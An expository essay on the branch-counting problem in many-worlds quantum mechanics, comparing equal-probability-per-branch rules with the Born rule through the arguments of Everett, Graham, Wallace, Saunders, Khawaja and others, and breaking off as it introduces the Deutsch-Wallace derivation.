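# The Branch-Counting Problem: Equal Probability per Branch or the Born Rule

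## Why does counting branches conflict with the Born rule?

The branch-counting problem is a difficulty about probability in the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, a measurement with several possible results yields all of them, each in its own branch of the physical world. Experiments agree with the Born rule, the standard rule for probabilities in quantum mechanics, which may give one of two branches a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. But if both branches are equally real, it seems natural to give each a probability of one half. Either this assignment is mistaken, and defenders of the interpretation need to explain why, or the interpretation contradicts the evidence. According to Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, the Everett interpretation is by a significant margin the most popular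 realist interpretation among surveyed physicists, where "realist" means that the theory describes what is actually there.

### Amplitudes and weights

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state. Take the spin of an electron, a property loosely like rotation, which a measurement along a chosen axis always finds to be either "up" or "down". Before the measurement the state may be a sum of the two:

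$$a\,|\text{up}\rangle + b\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

Such a sum is a superposition. The complex numbers $a$ and $b$ are the amplitudes of its two components. Each component's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, $|a|^2$ or $|b|^2$. Physicists scale the state so that the weights add up to 1. By the Born rule, the probability of a result equals the weight of its component. If $|a|^2 = 0.9$, about nine in ten electrons prepared this way turn out "up".

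It is tempting to think that each electron was up or down all along, and that the weights only record our ignorance. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains why this kind of reading fails, using the two-slit experiment. A beam of atoms meets a barrier with two slits and lands on a screen behind it. The state of each atom is a sum $\psi_1 + \psi_2$, one part for each slit, and the Born rule squares the whole sum:

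$$|\psi_1 + \psi_2|^2 = |\psi_1|^2 + |\psi_2|^2 + \text{a cross term}$$

The cross term is generally present, though it would be absent if every atom simply went through one slit or the other. As a result, atoms land in some places more often, and in others less often, than the two slits taken separately would allow. This effect, called interference, makes amplitudes look much more like the heights of overlapping waves than like measures of our ignorance about which slit an atom went through.

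In the traditional textbook account, a quantum state changes in two ways. Between measurements, it changes smoothly and deterministically, following the Schrödinger equation. At a measurement, it jumps at random to one of its components, with probabilities given by the Born rule. In *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (1957), Hugh Everett III removed the jump. He treated the observer as another physical system, such as a machine with a memory, and applied the Schrödinger equation to everything.

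### One measurement, two results

A good measuring device has to get the easy cases right. Given an electron that is definitely up, it should end up displaying "up", and likewise for down:

$$|\text{up}\rangle|\text{ready}\rangle \to |\text{up}\rangle|\text{reads up}\rangle$$

$$|\text{down}\rangle|\text{ready}\rangle \to |\text{down}\rangle|\text{reads down}\rangle$$

The Schrödinger equation is linear, which means that a sum of starting states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. The two easy cases therefore settle the hard one:

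$$(a|\text{up}\rangle + b|\text{down}\rangle)|\text{ready}\rangle \to a|\text{up}\rangle|\text{reads up}\rangle + b|\text{down}\rangle|\text{reads down}\rangle$$

The final state has two terms, one in which the device reads "up" and one in which it reads "down". An observer who looks at the device splits in the same way. The derivation does not depend on the sizes of $a$ and $b$, so both results occur unless one amplitude is exactly zero, even if $|a|^2$ is one in a billion. A second measurement on the same electron gives "up, up" in the first term and "down, down" in the second, so to the observer in each term, the first measurement seems to have made the electron jump to a definite spin.

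Everett used "the observer" for the single physical system and "the observers" for the different experiences in the different terms. He explained this choice, a way around the awkward grammar this creates, in a footnote to the long version of his thesis, which appears in *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, by Everett, Wheeler and colleagues (1973). Some early readers of the 1957 paper objected that nobody ever notices any splitting. Everett replied in a note added in proof that each term obeys the wave equation with "complete indifference" to whether the others are there, so the theory itself predicts that nobody will notice. He compared the objection to the old argument that the Earth can't be moving because we don't feel it move.

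Everett said less about which terms count as branches. The same state can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways, and the terms in most of these sums don't describe recognisable observers or devices. Most Everettians now appeal to decoherence. Air molecules and light constantly bounce off a pointer and become entangled with it, meaning that their state afterwards depends on where the pointer is. As this entanglement spreads through the surroundings, interference between "pointer here" and "pointer there" becomes far too small to matter. Blackshaw and Franklin stress that this takes no physics beyond the Schrödinger equation. Saunders (2021) notes in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* that even the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe is enough to cause decoherence in a speck of dust. On this account, a branch is a component of the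 state that describes a roughly classical course of events and barely interferes with the others.

Decoherence is so pervasive that a real measurement creates a great many branches for each result, and some physicists and philosophers deny that the number of branches is definite. The conflict with the Born rule is easiest to see with the simplifying assumption of one branch per result.

### Ten runs of the experiment

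Suppose an experimenter prepares ten electrons, each with weight 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down, and measures them one after another. Each measurement splits every existing branch in two, so after ten measurements there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ branches, one for every possible sequence of results. The weight of a branch is the product of the weights of its results, so a branch with $k$ ups has weight $0.9^k \times 0.1^{10-k}$. The weights range from about 0.35 for the all-up branch to one ten-billionth for the all-down branch.

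| Ups in ten runs | Number of branches | Share of branches | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 176 | 17.2% | under 0.001% |
| 4 to 6 | 672 | 65.6% | 1.3% |
| 7 or 8 | 165 | 16.1% | 25.1% |
| 9 or 10 | 11 | 1.1% | 73.6% |

Someone who gives every branch the same probability should expect four to six ups, and nine or more only about once in 93 attempts. The Born rule, which matches laboratory results, gives nine or more a probability of nearly three quarters and makes four to six unlikely.

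The two rules disagree more as the number of runs grows. After 100 runs, branches with at least 80 ups hold 99.9% of the weight but make up only about six in every ten billion branches. The rules agree in the special case where up and down have the same weight.

There is a further embarrassment for counting, which I think of as the more damaging one in practice, 

because it concerns something experimenters do every day. They can change how they prepare the electrons, and when they shift the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to, say, 0.6 and 0.4, the observed frequencies shift too. The number of branches does not. It is 1,024 either way, 11 of them with nine or more ups, so a rule that looks only at the count has nothing with which to follow the change.

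### What Everett proved in 1957

To describe what a typical observer would find recorded in memory, Everett needed a measure, a rule that assigns each branch a weight. He required the measure to be a positive function of the branch's amplitude. An amplitude has a size and a phase (its angle in the complex plane), but the phase is partly a matter of convention, so he let the measure depend only on the size. He also required additivity, which means that if several branches are grouped into one, its measure must be the sum of theirs.

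That is enough to fix the answer. The components are at right angles to one another in the space of states, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared amplitude of the lump is the sum of the squared amplitudes of its parts. Write the measure as a function $g$ of squared amplitude, and additivity becomes

$$g(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n) = g(x_1) + g(x_2) + \dots + g(x_n)$$

A positive function can satisfy this additivity condition only if $g(x) = cx$ for some constant $c$, and setting the total to 1 makes the measure equal to the weight. For example, combining nine components of weight 0.1 gives one component of weight 0.9, so the weights add up correctly. The unsquared amplitudes do not, because nine amplitudes of 0.316 sum to 2.85, while the combined component has an amplitude of 0.949. Counting each component as 1 also fails, because the total falls from nine to one.

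Everett also read additivity as a conservation law, under which the measure of a branch must equal the total measure of the branches it later splits into. He compared this with classical statistical mechanics, where physicists favour one way of measuring volumes of possible states because the laws of motion conserve it.

Everett's second result was a law of large numbers. As the number of runs grows, the total weight of all branches whose frequencies differ noticeably from the Born rule probabilities shrinks towards zero, and it does so exponentially fast, as Saunders (2021) points out in *The Everett Interpretation*. Everett concluded that the usual predictions hold for almost all observers.

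"Almost all" here means almost all by weight, so the argument doesn't show that weight is probability. There is also a law of large numbers for counting. After 100 runs of the experiment above, about 96% of the branches have between 40 and 60 ups, and with more runs nearly every branch, by count, comes close to half. Both theorems are true, and anyone who dismisses the deviant branches because their weight is tiny is already treating weight as probability. *When Worlds Collide* objects that although observers who see the wrong frequencies may live in worlds of very small measure, it isn't clear why one should leave them out of the count.

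Conservation over time does not rule out counting by itself either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics* notes that a proportional counting measure over descendant branches would have been just as consistent. For example, one could divide a branch's measure equally among its immediate successors, and the total would stay the same at every split. Everett's other requirement, that the measure depend on amplitude, excludes this, but someone who favours counting has no reason to accept that requirement.

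Everett never claimed to have derived probabilities for individual results. He called an early draft "Wave Mechanics Without Probability" and told readers to translate his probabilistic language back into talk of measures. His theorem yields forecasts only if we also assume that observers should expect their own records to be typical by weight, which Everett did not propose. Saunders considers the theorem necessary but not sufficient for reading weight as probability. He also defends Everett on the deviant branches, arguing that every theory of probability allows misleading runs of luck, and that such runs happen somewhere in a large enough universe even without branching. This defense seems right, but it only removes an objection to treating weight as probability and doesn't give a reason to do so.

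The counting rule was proposed by Everettians themselves. According to Saunders, it was first stated by Neill Graham, a student of Bryce DeWitt, the physicist who did more than anyone to popularise many worlds. *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* quotes Graham's 1973 objection that Everett's measure is "completely contradicted by a simple count of the worlds involved", although in Everett's own view those worlds are all on the same footing. Graham took the two-term state after a measurement to describe exactly two worlds, which are equally probable as long as neither amplitude is zero.

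Graham still hoped to recover the Born rule by counting worlds in a more realistic model, in which an apparatus with many moving parts first measures the relative frequency and an observer then reads the apparatus. *Against Many-Worlds Interpretations* finds the derivation circular, and Saunders calls Graham's alternative ad hoc. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Everett wrote "bullshit" in his copy of DeWitt's article, beside the passage that presented Graham's discussion.

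### Two questions about probability

Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, distinguishes two problems that tend to be confused, using labels he credits to the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The incoherence problem is how a result can have a probability between 0 and 1 when it is certain to occur in some branch. A common answer is that observers can be uncertain which branch they are in, even if they know everything about the world as a whole. The quantitative problem is why such probabilities, assuming they make sense, should equal the weights. Branch counting belongs to the quantitative problem because it assumes there are probabilities to assign and gives them different values.

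The simplest version of branch counting, which Wallace calls "naive branch counting", treats all the branches that exist at a given time as equally probable. One reply is that branches with different amplitudes differ physically, so no symmetry between them justifies equal probabilities. But this doesn't explain why an observer should be more likely to find themselves in a branch with a larger amplitude. As Saunders (2024) concedes in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, it is not obvious how differences in amplitude alone produce differences in probability.

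Much of the counting rule's appeal comes from the physics. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, multiplying a whole branch by a constant such as 0.0001 doesn't change how events unfold inside it. Its inhabitants have the same thoughts, and no instrument inside it can measure its amplitude. On the usual view, a branch of weight 0.1 also exists as fully as one of weight 0.9, though the physicist Lev Vaidman has suggested that amplitude might be something like a degree of existence. If there are $n$ equally real branches and an observer could be in any of them, a probability of $1/n$ for each is perhaps the most natural assignment to try, as Khawaja remarks.

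## Is there a definite number of branches to count?

Assigning a credence of $1/n$ to each branch requires a definite number of branches, $n$, and David Wallace argues in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012) that there isn't one. Khawaja rejects this argument but considers it by far the most popular objection to branch counting.

### Branches without a number

Branches don't appear in the Schrödinger equation. Wallace views them as patterns in the quantum state, much as a hurricane is a pattern in the air. He counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well, a criterion he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One of his examples, which Khawaja reproduces, shows how decoherence produces these patterns.

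A particle is in a superposition of two places, with amplitudes $a$ and $b$. A second particle flies in and scatters off it, leaving in state $\phi_1$ if the first particle is in one place and in state $\phi_2$ if it is in the other. The two particles are now entangled. Physicists describe the first particle on its own with a density matrix, a table with the weights on its diagonal and the interference terms off it:

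$$\begin{pmatrix} |a|^2 & ab^*\langle\phi_2|\phi_1\rangle \\ a^*b\,\langle\phi_1|\phi_2\rangle & |b|^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factor $\langle\phi_2|\phi_1\rangle$ measures how much the two outgoing states overlap. It is 1 if the second particle leaves in the same state either way, and 0 if its final state perfectly reveals where the first particle was.

Suppose each collision multiplies the off-diagonal terms by 0.9. After 10 collisions the factor is 0.35, after 100 it is about 0.00003, and after 1,000 about $10^{-46}$, but it never reaches zero. If we say that one branch has become two once the factor falls below one in a million, the split happens at the 132nd collision. A threshold of one in a billion delays it to the 197th, and the physics gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

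Describing branches requires choosing a graining, which divides space into cells and time into steps. A finer graining gives more branches, until the cells are so small that neighbouring ones interfere appreciably and no longer qualify as separate branches. For a speck of dust that interacts only with the microwave background, figures in Saunders imply that interference remains possible over about ten micrometres after one second, and over about one micrometre after a hundred seconds. Because interference returns gradually as the cells shrink, there is no finest graining whose branches could count as the true ones. Wallace concludes that the question of how many branches there are "does not, ultimately, make sense".

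Branch counting needs only the ratios of branch numbers, which could be stable even if the total were vague. In his August 2026 chapter, Wallace extends the argument to ratios as well. One description may give 100 branches and a finer one 10,000, and he sees no reason to expect the ratios to stay even approximately the same. Suppose the 100 branches are 50 "up" and 50 "down", and the finer description divides each up-branch into 190 and each down-branch into 10, perhaps because a detector in the up channel sets off a cascade of small events. Up now has 9,500 of the 10,000 branches, so credence in "up" rises from 0.5 to 0.95 although only the description has changed.

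Wallace sees no reason to expect stability, but that is weaker than a proof of instability, and his chapter offers no calculation. Saunders is more cautious. He points out that heat fluctuations, sound waves and scattered light all cause branching as soon as someone opens the laboratory door, so the number of ways in which an apparatus can come to read "up" is undefined. But he allows that this could be "work in progress". If a finest decohering graining were found, and the ratios of branch numbers proved insensitive to further changes, a counting rule could be defined, which might discredit the Everett interpretation.

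### Can a counting rule live with vagueness?

In *Everett and the Born Rule*, the physicist Alastair Rae (2008) accepts that the number of branches is unstable but uses this to argue against the Everett interpretation. He argues that if the chance of a result is proportional to its number of branches, and these numbers fluctuate wildly, then results should be unpredictable, as a flow becomes when turbulence sets in. A detector placed only in the up channel would add branches there, so experimenters should see more ups than downs even when the two have equal weight. They don't, and Rae takes this to falsify the interpretation. He thinks it perverse to keep the interpretation while discarding the reasoning that leads to the bad prediction.

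To show that extra splitting matters, he imagines a box that releases a black ball and a white ball together, and an experimenter who draws one of them at random. If the black ball first passes through a device that releases three black balls for each one that enters, the experimenter will draw black three times as often as white, even if she cares only about the colour. The example is sound, but it relies on every ball being equally likely to be drawn, and the dispute is about whether anything similar holds for branches.

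Rae has a separate argument for that assumption. Since a branch's amplitude makes no difference inside it, he thinks observers could not learn about amplitudes from results, yet physicists evidently do. Saunders answers such demands, like the worry about deviant branches, by pointing out that no theory of probability guarantees that records will match chances. Again, this will persuade only those who already treat weight as probability. So Rae's objection doesn't refute the interpretation, but it does show that Wallace's argument by itself, even if it succeeds, only removes a competitor to the Born rule and gives no reason to adopt the rule.

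Khawaja questions whether the lack of a definite number of branches rules out branch counting as a competitor to the Born rule. He compares counting with the Principal Principle, the widely accepted norm that credences should match known objective chances. Some chances may be vague. Those in statistical mechanics, for example, arguably depend on the universe having begun in a state of very low entropy, and "very low" has no exact boundary. Yet nobody concludes that we should stop using them as a guide.

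Khawaja offers two ways of doing the same for branches. The first lets credences be intervals. If the admissible definitions of "branch" give "up" between 40% and 60% of the branches, one's credence in "up" is the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. The second uses supervaluationism, a standard treatment of vague words on which a statement is true if it is true under every admissible way of making its terms precise. No exact credence is then the correct one, but "credence in up should lie between 0.4 and 0.6" is true. Khawaja argues that "you should not in general follow the Born rule" is also true, because the counts do not vary with the amplitudes under any admissible definition.

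Both proposals are coherent, and they show that vagueness alone does not rule out a counting rule. Their usefulness depends on how wide the range is. If the admissible grainings give "up" anything from 5% to 95% of the branches, a ticket that pays a dollar on "up" may be worth anything from 5 to 95 cents. The range would be the same whether the weight of "up" was 0.9 or 0.1, and almost any run of results would be compatible with it. Supervaluationism has the same problem, since even "up is more likely than down" would be true on some grainings and false on others. The comparison with statistical mechanics breaks down here. Shifting the boundary of "very low entropy" presumably makes no noticeable difference to the chance that an ice cube melts in warm water, which is why vague chances can still guide people. Khawaja needs ratios that are at least roughly stable. Wallace doubts that branches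 have them, and the question remains unsettled.

His negative claim is harder to rebut. Some graining may give "up" 90% of the branches, but if the counts stay fixed when the amplitudes change, it will still give 90% after an experimenter changes the weight of "up" to 0.6. So the Born rule would still be wrong as a general policy for anyone who ought to count branches. Khawaja argues separately that people ought to count them, using his own rule of counting branches at the moment of observation. An uninformative range of credences threatens the Born rule only if some argument of that sort succeeds, in which case Everettians would end up roughly where Rae puts them, with a theory that predicts almost nothing.

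### Does decoherence presuppose the Born rule?

Wallace's argument relies on decoherence, which shrinks the off-diagonal terms without removing them, so he needs a justification for ignoring what is left. Dawid and Thébault (2015) argue in *Many worlds* that the only plausible justification is the Born rule itself. Small numbers are not always negligible. The time coordinate has small values in the early universe, for example, but cosmologists still include that period. We can neglect small entries in a density matrix, they argue, because we know that they represent improbable measurement results. The philosopher David Baker had made a similar charge in 2007, arguing that Everettians reason in a circle if they identify branches by dismissing low-weight events as unlikely and then derive the Born rule for agents in those branches.

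Dawid and Thébault think the problem goes beyond circularity. Wallace derives the Born rule from axioms about rational choice, which apply only to agents in branches that have already separated. But they argue that decoherence requires a Born rule that covers the entire state, including the parts where no agent could exist. They also accuse Everettians of "ontological prejudice" for dropping interference terms because they are tiny while keeping branches that may be just as tiny.

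One could reply that interference terms are normally far smaller than even the branch with the least weight. Dawid and Thébault find this plausible but deny that Wallace can use it. They say that knowing how small the smallest branch is requires an estimate of how many branches there are, and Wallace says there is no such number. Their objection seems too quick, because for any particular graining, one can compare the weights of the branches with the interference between them without first deciding which graining is right.

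Saunders answers more directly that decoherence can be described without the language of probability. Physicists do speak of probabilities "peaked" on histories that obey nearly classical laws, but they can say instead that the *amplitudes* are peaked there, which describes the shape of the state. To check whether a small term matters to a measurement, they can include the measuring device in the calculation, as Everett did, and see whether the position of its pointer depends on that term. Saunders adds that scientists test a theory as a whole, so demanding separate empirical support for each part is unreasonable.

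Franklin's *Incoherent?* (2023) illustrates this answer with Hyperion, a moon of Saturn that moves chaotically. If Hyperion were isolated, quantum interference would make its motion depart radically from the classical prediction in less than 20 years. Sunlight alone is enough to prevent this, in about $10^{-53}$ seconds by one estimate, though nobody should take the exact figure seriously. Franklin also describes computer models of a simpler chaotic system. Without decoherence, the quantum solution soon looks nothing like the classical one, but the two roughly agree when decoherence is included. The interference terms then no longer affect how each component evolves, and Franklin argues that this, rather than their probability, is why we may drop them. He points out that probability could hardly justify dropping them at this stage, because squared amplitudes don't behave like probabilities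 while interference is strong, as between the slits and the screen in the two-slit experiment.

I find this convincing as far as interference is concerned.

It does not cover the related step of ignoring whole branches of tiny weight in which, say, Hyperion does something quite different. Adlam and Barandes (2026) press this point in *Against Many Worlds*. An astronomer who treats a slightly flattened planet as a sphere can work out the size of the error, because Newton's theory gives predictions both with and without the approximation. Adlam and Barandes argue that until Everettians have linked amplitude to probability, their theory gives no definite prediction of what we should observe if the freak branches stay in, so there is nothing to compare.

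That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to derive the Born rule, but it doesn't support the counting rule, because if decoherence can't pick out branches without the Born rule, there are no branches to count without it.

### Cells of equal amplitude

Saunders agrees with Wallace that the ordinary count is hopeless, but thinks that a better way of counting exists. His main complaint about the ordinary count is that it jumps. Take the state

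$$\cos\theta\,|\text{up}\rangle + i\sin\theta\,|\text{down}\rangle$$

and suppose that, on some fixed graining, a measurement produces 600 up-branches and 400 down-branches. These numbers depend on how the apparatus responds to each spin, and they stay the same for every $\theta$ at which both amplitudes differ from zero. As $\theta$ shrinks, the state approaches pure "up" smoothly, yet the share of down-branches stays at 40% until $\theta$ is exactly zero, when it drops to nothing.

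In a laboratory $\theta$ is never exactly zero, because nobody can align two magnets perfectly. An error of a tenth of a degree gives "down" a weight of about one in a million. The ordinary count would still give "down" 40% of the branches, so electrons carefully prepared as "up" should turn out "down" 40% of the time. Including branches of zero amplitude would remove the jump, but then the count would not depend on the state.

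Saunders takes his remedy from Ludwig Boltzmann, who faced a similar problem with gases in the 1870s. The exact state of a gas is a point in phase space, the space of all possible positions and momenta of its particles. Any observable condition of the gas, such as a given temperature and volume, corresponds to infinitely many points, so counting points is useless. Boltzmann instead divided phase space into small cells of equal volume and counted those. The number of cells for each condition depends on the cell size, but the ratio of the numbers for two conditions hardly does, and the rounding error vanishes as the cells shrink.

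Saunders does the same with the quantum state. He fixes a small amplitude $\tau$ and divides the state into decohering histories that each have an amplitude of that size, and therefore a weight of $\tau^2$. Since weights add up, the number of cells for a result is

$$N \approx \frac{\text{weight of the result}}{\tau^2}$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and cells of weight 0.001, "up" gets 900 cells and "down" gets 100. Cells a tenth of that weight give 9,000 and 1,000. Nine tenths of the branches show "up" either way, as the Born rule requires. The jump disappears too:

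| $\theta$ | Weight of "down" (rounded) | Ordinary count: share of "down" | Cells of weight 0.001: share of "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.4° | 0.1 | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| 5.7° | 0.01 | 400 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| 1.8° | 0.001 | 400 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 0° | 0 | none | none |

A weight smaller than one cell requires smaller cells, but decoherence limits how small they can be at any given moment. Saunders replies that branching continues after the experiment, so longer histories allow ever smaller cells and the rounding error tends to zero.

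If this works, the 0.9 probability of "up" describes how common "up" is among existing branches, and the intuition that every branch counts equally becomes an argument for the Born rule. Khawaja thinks that reconciling counting with the Born rule is the most promising strategy Everettians have, but he doubts that Saunders has managed it. Decoherence already supplies a criterion for branches, namely that interference between them is sufficiently weak. Khawaja argues that no choice of threshold for this interference gives branch numbers that follow the weights. Saunders's cells group parts of the state by amplitude, without consistent regard to how strongly they interfere, so it is unclear why they should count as branches. Everettians could add a law that ties branch numbers to weights, but they would lose much of the simplicity that attracted them to the theory.

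Saunders requires his cells to decohere, so they don't conflict with decoherence. But many other grainings also decohere, including the one that gave 600 and 400. The vagueness Wallace described allows those grainings as well as Saunders's choice of equal amplitudes.

His reason for the choice is continuity, which doesn't persuade Khawaja either. The Schrödinger equation needs a state that changes smoothly, but a rule for setting credences doesn't alter the state. Physics also has legitimate quantities that change abruptly. For example, a function that equals 1 if a system has an exactly definite energy and 0 otherwise will jump under the slightest disturbance. Khawaja seems right that the mathematics doesn't forbid a discontinuous rule. The misaligned magnets make a stronger case against one, since a rule that predicts 40% "down" for electrons carefully prepared as "up" plainly contradicts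 experience. But a critic of the Everett interpretation can agree and blame the interpretation. Saunders accepts that this would be the right response if there were no better way of counting.

One might also suspect that this method assumes the Born rule from the start, since treating cells of equal weight as equally probable makes probability equal to weight. Saunders grants that "there is something to this objection", but answers that amplitude determines the structure of the quantum state, and with it the branching. That makes it a far less arbitrary basis for cells than, say, the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch. The squaring comes from the geometry of the space of states. Other measures of length would lead to a cube rule or a fourth-power rule, but they don't define right angles, which quantum mechanics needs.

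Planck, Bose, Einstein and Dirac all used the method of counting equal cells to work out the behaviour of light and gases. This precedent is evidence against the charge that Saunders invented the method to get the answer he wanted. It gives less support for assigning equal probability to branches because, as Saunders acknowledges, physicists and philosophers still dispute whether Boltzmann's cell counts are probabilities at all. Adlam and Barandes raise the same doubt about any count of branches. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, there is no 43% probability of anything until someone draws a marble, and no such draw takes place in a branching universe. To justify treating equal-amplitude branches as equally probable, Saunders uses a symmetry argument by the physicist David Deutsch about how a rational agent should bet.

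## Is equal probability per branch a rational rule?

Even if there is a definite number of branches on some graining, Wallace has another objection to naive branch counting, which is that the probability of a result depends on when the branches are counted. Suppose an experimenter measures the spin of an electron. If the result is "up", she measures a second electron, and if it is "down", she stops. After the first measurement there are two branches, so the naive rule gives "up" a probability of 1/2. After the second there are three: up-up, up-down and down. The first result was "up" in two of them, so its probability has risen to 2/3, even though she did nothing more to the first electron.

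Probabilities can't behave like this. By the law of total probability, the later value has to be an average over the earlier alternatives, and a first result of "up" stays "up" whatever happens next:

$$\Pr(\text{up, later}) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

Saunders concludes that the naive rule is not a coherent probability rule. Following it also costs money. Suppose the experimenter keeps her eyes shut throughout and trades at prices she thinks fair. After the first measurement, she pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first result was "down". After the second, she values the ticket at 33 cents and sells it for that amount, which leaves her 17 cents poorer in every branch.

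### Outcome counting and signals faster than light

Outcome counting removes the inconsistency by dividing a branch's probability only when that branch splits. The first measurement gives each branch 1/2. The second splits only the up-branch, so up-up and up-down get 1/4 each and down keeps its 1/2. The probability that the first result is "up" is therefore 1/2 both before and after the second measurement. Saunders finds this rule "if anything more intuitive" than the naive one. It still ignores amplitudes, so it conflicts with the Born rule as much as the naive rule does. But a critic of the Everett interpretation can now raise this conflict without relying on an incoherent rule.

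Saunders objects that outcome counting would allow signals faster than light, a result he credits to McQueen and Vaidman's *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability* (2018). They imagine a particle in an equal superposition of three far-apart places, A, B and C, spaced evenly around a circle with an identical detector at each. The arrangement looks the same after a third of a turn, so each detector should find the particle with probability 1/3. Now someone far from A steers the B and C parts together so that they interfere and form a single wave packet at a fourth place, D:

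$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\left(|a\rangle + |b\rangle + |c\rangle\right) \to \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}|a\rangle + \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,|d\rangle$$

Only two outcomes remain, so outcome counting gives A a probability of 1/2. A single particle wouldn't reveal the change, but 900 identically prepared particles would. An observer at A should expect about 300 clicks if her colleagues leave B and C alone and about 450 if they merge them, with random fluctuations of only about 15. Her colleagues could therefore send her a message faster than light. Under the Born rule, the probability at A is 1/3 whether or not they merge B and C, so they can't signal her this way.

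McQueen and Vaidman give this argument for theories in which measurement really collapses the state. For many worlds, they rely on local supervenience, the principle that whatever happens in a region depends only on the quantum description of that region and its immediate vicinity. Alex is asleep at A and wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on whether the detector there has clicked. Merging the distant packets doesn't change the local description at A, so Alex's credence in a click should stay at 1/3. Gao (2025) objects that this local description, a density matrix containing both results, applies to Alex before he branches but not after he has ended up in one of the rooms.

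A believer in counting could reply that nothing travels to A when the packets merge, and that only the global count of branches changes. But by that count, the observer at A would read the message correctly in most branches, and no laboratory has ever received such a message. Saunders recognises that a sceptic can treat the conflict with relativity as further evidence against the Everett interpretation. The signalling argument shows that outcome counting conflicts with experience, as ordinary Born-rule statistics had already shown, but not that someone who really lived in a branching universe would be irrational to follow it.

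### Counting at the moment of looking

Khawaja accepts the timing objection to the naive rule but thinks outcome counting uses the wrong moment. He compares two versions of the experiment in which a second measurement is made only if the first result is "up". In one, the observer opens her eyes straight after the first measurement, when there is one branch of each kind, so her credence in "up" should be 1/2. In the other, she keeps her eyes closed until the second measurement is over. Two of the three branches she might then be in are up-branches, so her credence should be 2/3. The branching is the same in both versions, but indexed branch counting gives different credences because the observer counts the branches that exist when she looks. Outcome counting gives 1/2 in both.

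Khawaja chooses this moment because people test theories when they look at results. If a theory's probabilities varied wildly beforehand but always matched the Born rule at the moment of observation, the theory would fit all our evidence. Once the observer has seen the result, her credence goes to 1 or 0, so later branching no longer matters.

Each result has a single moment of observation, so the rule avoids the timing objection. But it has the strange consequence that an observer's credence depends on when she looks. Suppose a device will split the up-branch into 999 branches. An observer who waits for it to finish before looking should be 99.9% confident of "up", whatever the amplitudes, while one who looks beforehand should be 50% confident. Khawaja accepts this dependence because such credences concern the observer's location and are not chances, and he compares them with a well-known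 answer to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle about self-locating belief.

One of his two arguments for the rule starts from the idea that credences should be as accurate as possible. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth, where truth is 1 and falsehood 0. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ branches at the moment of observation are up-branches, and the observer's credence in "up" is $\delta$. Each successor in an up-branch has an error of $(1-\delta)^2$, and each of the others has an error of $\delta^2$. The total is

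$$E(\delta) = m(1-\delta)^2 + (n-m)\,\delta^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{d\delta} = 2n\delta - 2m$$

The derivative is zero at $\delta = m/n$, and the second derivative, $2n$, is positive, so the total error is smallest there. With two up-branches out of three, a credence of 2/3 gives a total error of 0.67, against 0.75 for a credence of 1/2 and 0.83 for 0.9.

An Everettian can accept the calculus and change the sum. If she multiplies each successor's error by the weight of the branch, and the up-branches have a total weight of $w$, she has to minimise

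$$w(1-\delta)^2 + (1-w)\,\delta^2$$

and the answer is $\delta = w$, the Born rule. So the argument rests on the premise that all successors count equally, which is exactly what defenders of the Born rule reject.

Khawaja knows this and defends the premise. A successor in a low-amplitude branch has the same nervous system as any other, so someone who wants to minimise pain should mind pain there just as much. If we weight successors by squared amplitude, we may have to inflict unbearable pain on millions of them to give a modest benefit to a handful with larger amplitudes. He notes that Greaves and the philosopher David Papineau, who both favour such weighting, seem to take it as primitive. McQueen and Vaidman instead offer an analogy: someone who is kidnapped, blindfolded and left at a random point in America should not think every state equally likely. But land area matters there because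 the location is chosen at random over land, and no such process places observers in branches.

The pain example is hard to dismiss, but adding up pain over successors also has an implausible consequence. Wallace estimates that people branch at least trillions of times a second, so an ordinary toothache would become vastly worse from one second to the next without feeling any different.

Khawaja's other argument appeals to exchangeability, a standard requirement in statistics that sequences with the same number of each result should get the same credence, whatever their order. If you know that two of three coin tosses landed heads but not which two, exchangeable credences give each toss a 2/3 probability of heads. Likewise, there are $n!$ ways to distribute $n$ observers over $n$ branches, and every arrangement puts the same number of observers in up-branches, so all arrangements should be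 equally probable. You occupy any particular branch in $(n-1)!$ of them, which gives

$$\frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac1n$$

for each branch and $m/n$ for "up". Khawaja considers this much weaker than a general principle that we should treat all possibilities alike. He adds that knowledge of frequencies normally overrides other considerations. A die may look perfectly symmetrical, but if you somehow learn that half of the next ten rolls will be threes, your credence in a three on the next roll should be 1/2.

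Statisticians, however, impose exchangeability only on trials they have no reason to tell apart. They wouldn't impose it on three tosses if they knew the first came from a bent coin. Swapping observers between a branch of weight 0.9 and a branch of weight 0.1 is harmless only if amplitude has no bearing on where one should expect to be, which is the disputed premise.

### The Deutsch-Wallace derivation

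Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational agents in a branching universe must follow the Born rule. Wallace rebuilt the argument in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002), making its Everettian assumptions explicit, and turned it into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). The approach defines credences by bets, so an agent can have them without being uncertain about anything. As March (2023) explains in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, an agent has credence $p$ in a result if she would pay $p$ dollars for her successors to receive one dollar in every branch where it occurs.

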